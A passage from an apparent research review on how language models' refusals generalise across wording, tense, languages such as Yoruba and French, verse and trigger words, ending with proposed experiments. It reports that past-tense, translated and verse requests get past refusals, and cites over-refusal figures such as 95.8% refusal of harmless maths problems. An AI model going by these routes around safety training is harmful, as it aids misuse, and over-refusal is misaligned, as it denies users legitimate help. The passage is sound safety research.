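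Adding suitable harmless examples reduced the refusal of harmless requests. The fine-tuned model refused 95.8% of school maths problems with about 22,000 general examples, but only 1.0% with 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful requests. However, harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Coverage therefore includes the harmless requests in the data as well as the harmful ones. If a form appears in the training data mostly in attacks that the model must refuse, the model may learn to refuse the form itself. This could explain the refusal of harmless look-alike text, but Xue and colleagues did not test encodings.

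Individual words also influence refusal even when they are unrelated to the request. In their study of vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated harmful word to the end of prompts that eight models had answered, which raised refusal by 10 to 49 points. In the model they studied most closely, refusal rose even on prompts where the model could identify the extra word when asked separately. They also replaced one word in harmless prompts that models refused, which lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word they expected to have no effect changed refusal by at most 2 points.

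Harmful content affects refusal more than telltale words do. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compared harmful and harmless prompts with and without such words, and found regression coefficients of 5.12 for harmful content and 2.20 for the words. Telltale words also have difficulty explaining the effect of the past tense, because past-tense requests usually keep the words that name the harm and still get answers.

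The explanation that particular words trigger refusal also partly depends on a shared representation. A French word can trigger refusal only if the model links its meaning to that of an English word it learned to refuse, or if the safety data included French examples that taught it directly. Researchers could compare these two routes by adding translated harmful words to harmless requests in languages that the safety data left out.

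### Meaning and comprehension

Some apparent effects of wording are effects of meaning. Bianchi and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with hateful or controversial claims, then asked them to argue for the same claims. Even a model without safety training usually gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion, but complied when asked to argue for the claim. These are different requests, so the different answers do not show that refusal failed to transfer.

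The past tense often changes a request's meaning in the same way, which is the strongest reason to take preserved meaning seriously as an explanation. This change of meaning also explains why setting a request in the past made answers less safe in Hausa, a language without tense. But many answers to past-tense requests still contained what the original request asked for, so the change of meaning does not make those answers acceptable.

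Lost meaning explains the results for verse and Yoruba less easily, because both can preserve the request. The verse studies also disguised some requests, so lost meaning may explain part of their effect. But a good translation into Yoruba loses little meaning, and three open models still answered most harmful requests in Yoruba.

Poor comprehension cannot fully explain those answers either. Miao and colleagues give an example in which a model complied with a harmful request in a less-resourced language, even though it answered a general-knowledge question correctly in that language. Comprehension is better seen as a precondition for the other explanations, since a model must be able to read a request before its meaning, words or representation can affect refusal.

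### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could pretrain a base model on data with known refusals removed, then train it to refuse only present-tense English requests. They would then test it on harmful and matched harmless requests in French, the past tense, the future tense, verse and look-alike characters. If coverage explains the difference, the model should fail to refuse harmful requests in French about as often as in the other untrained forms. If a shared representation explains it, the model should still refuse them in French but not in the past tense.

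Researchers could train a model further to refuse past-tense requests in English, then test it on past-tense requests in French. The new refusals should carry over if the model's representation of tense is shared across the two languages, but not if the model learned to recognise only English verb forms.
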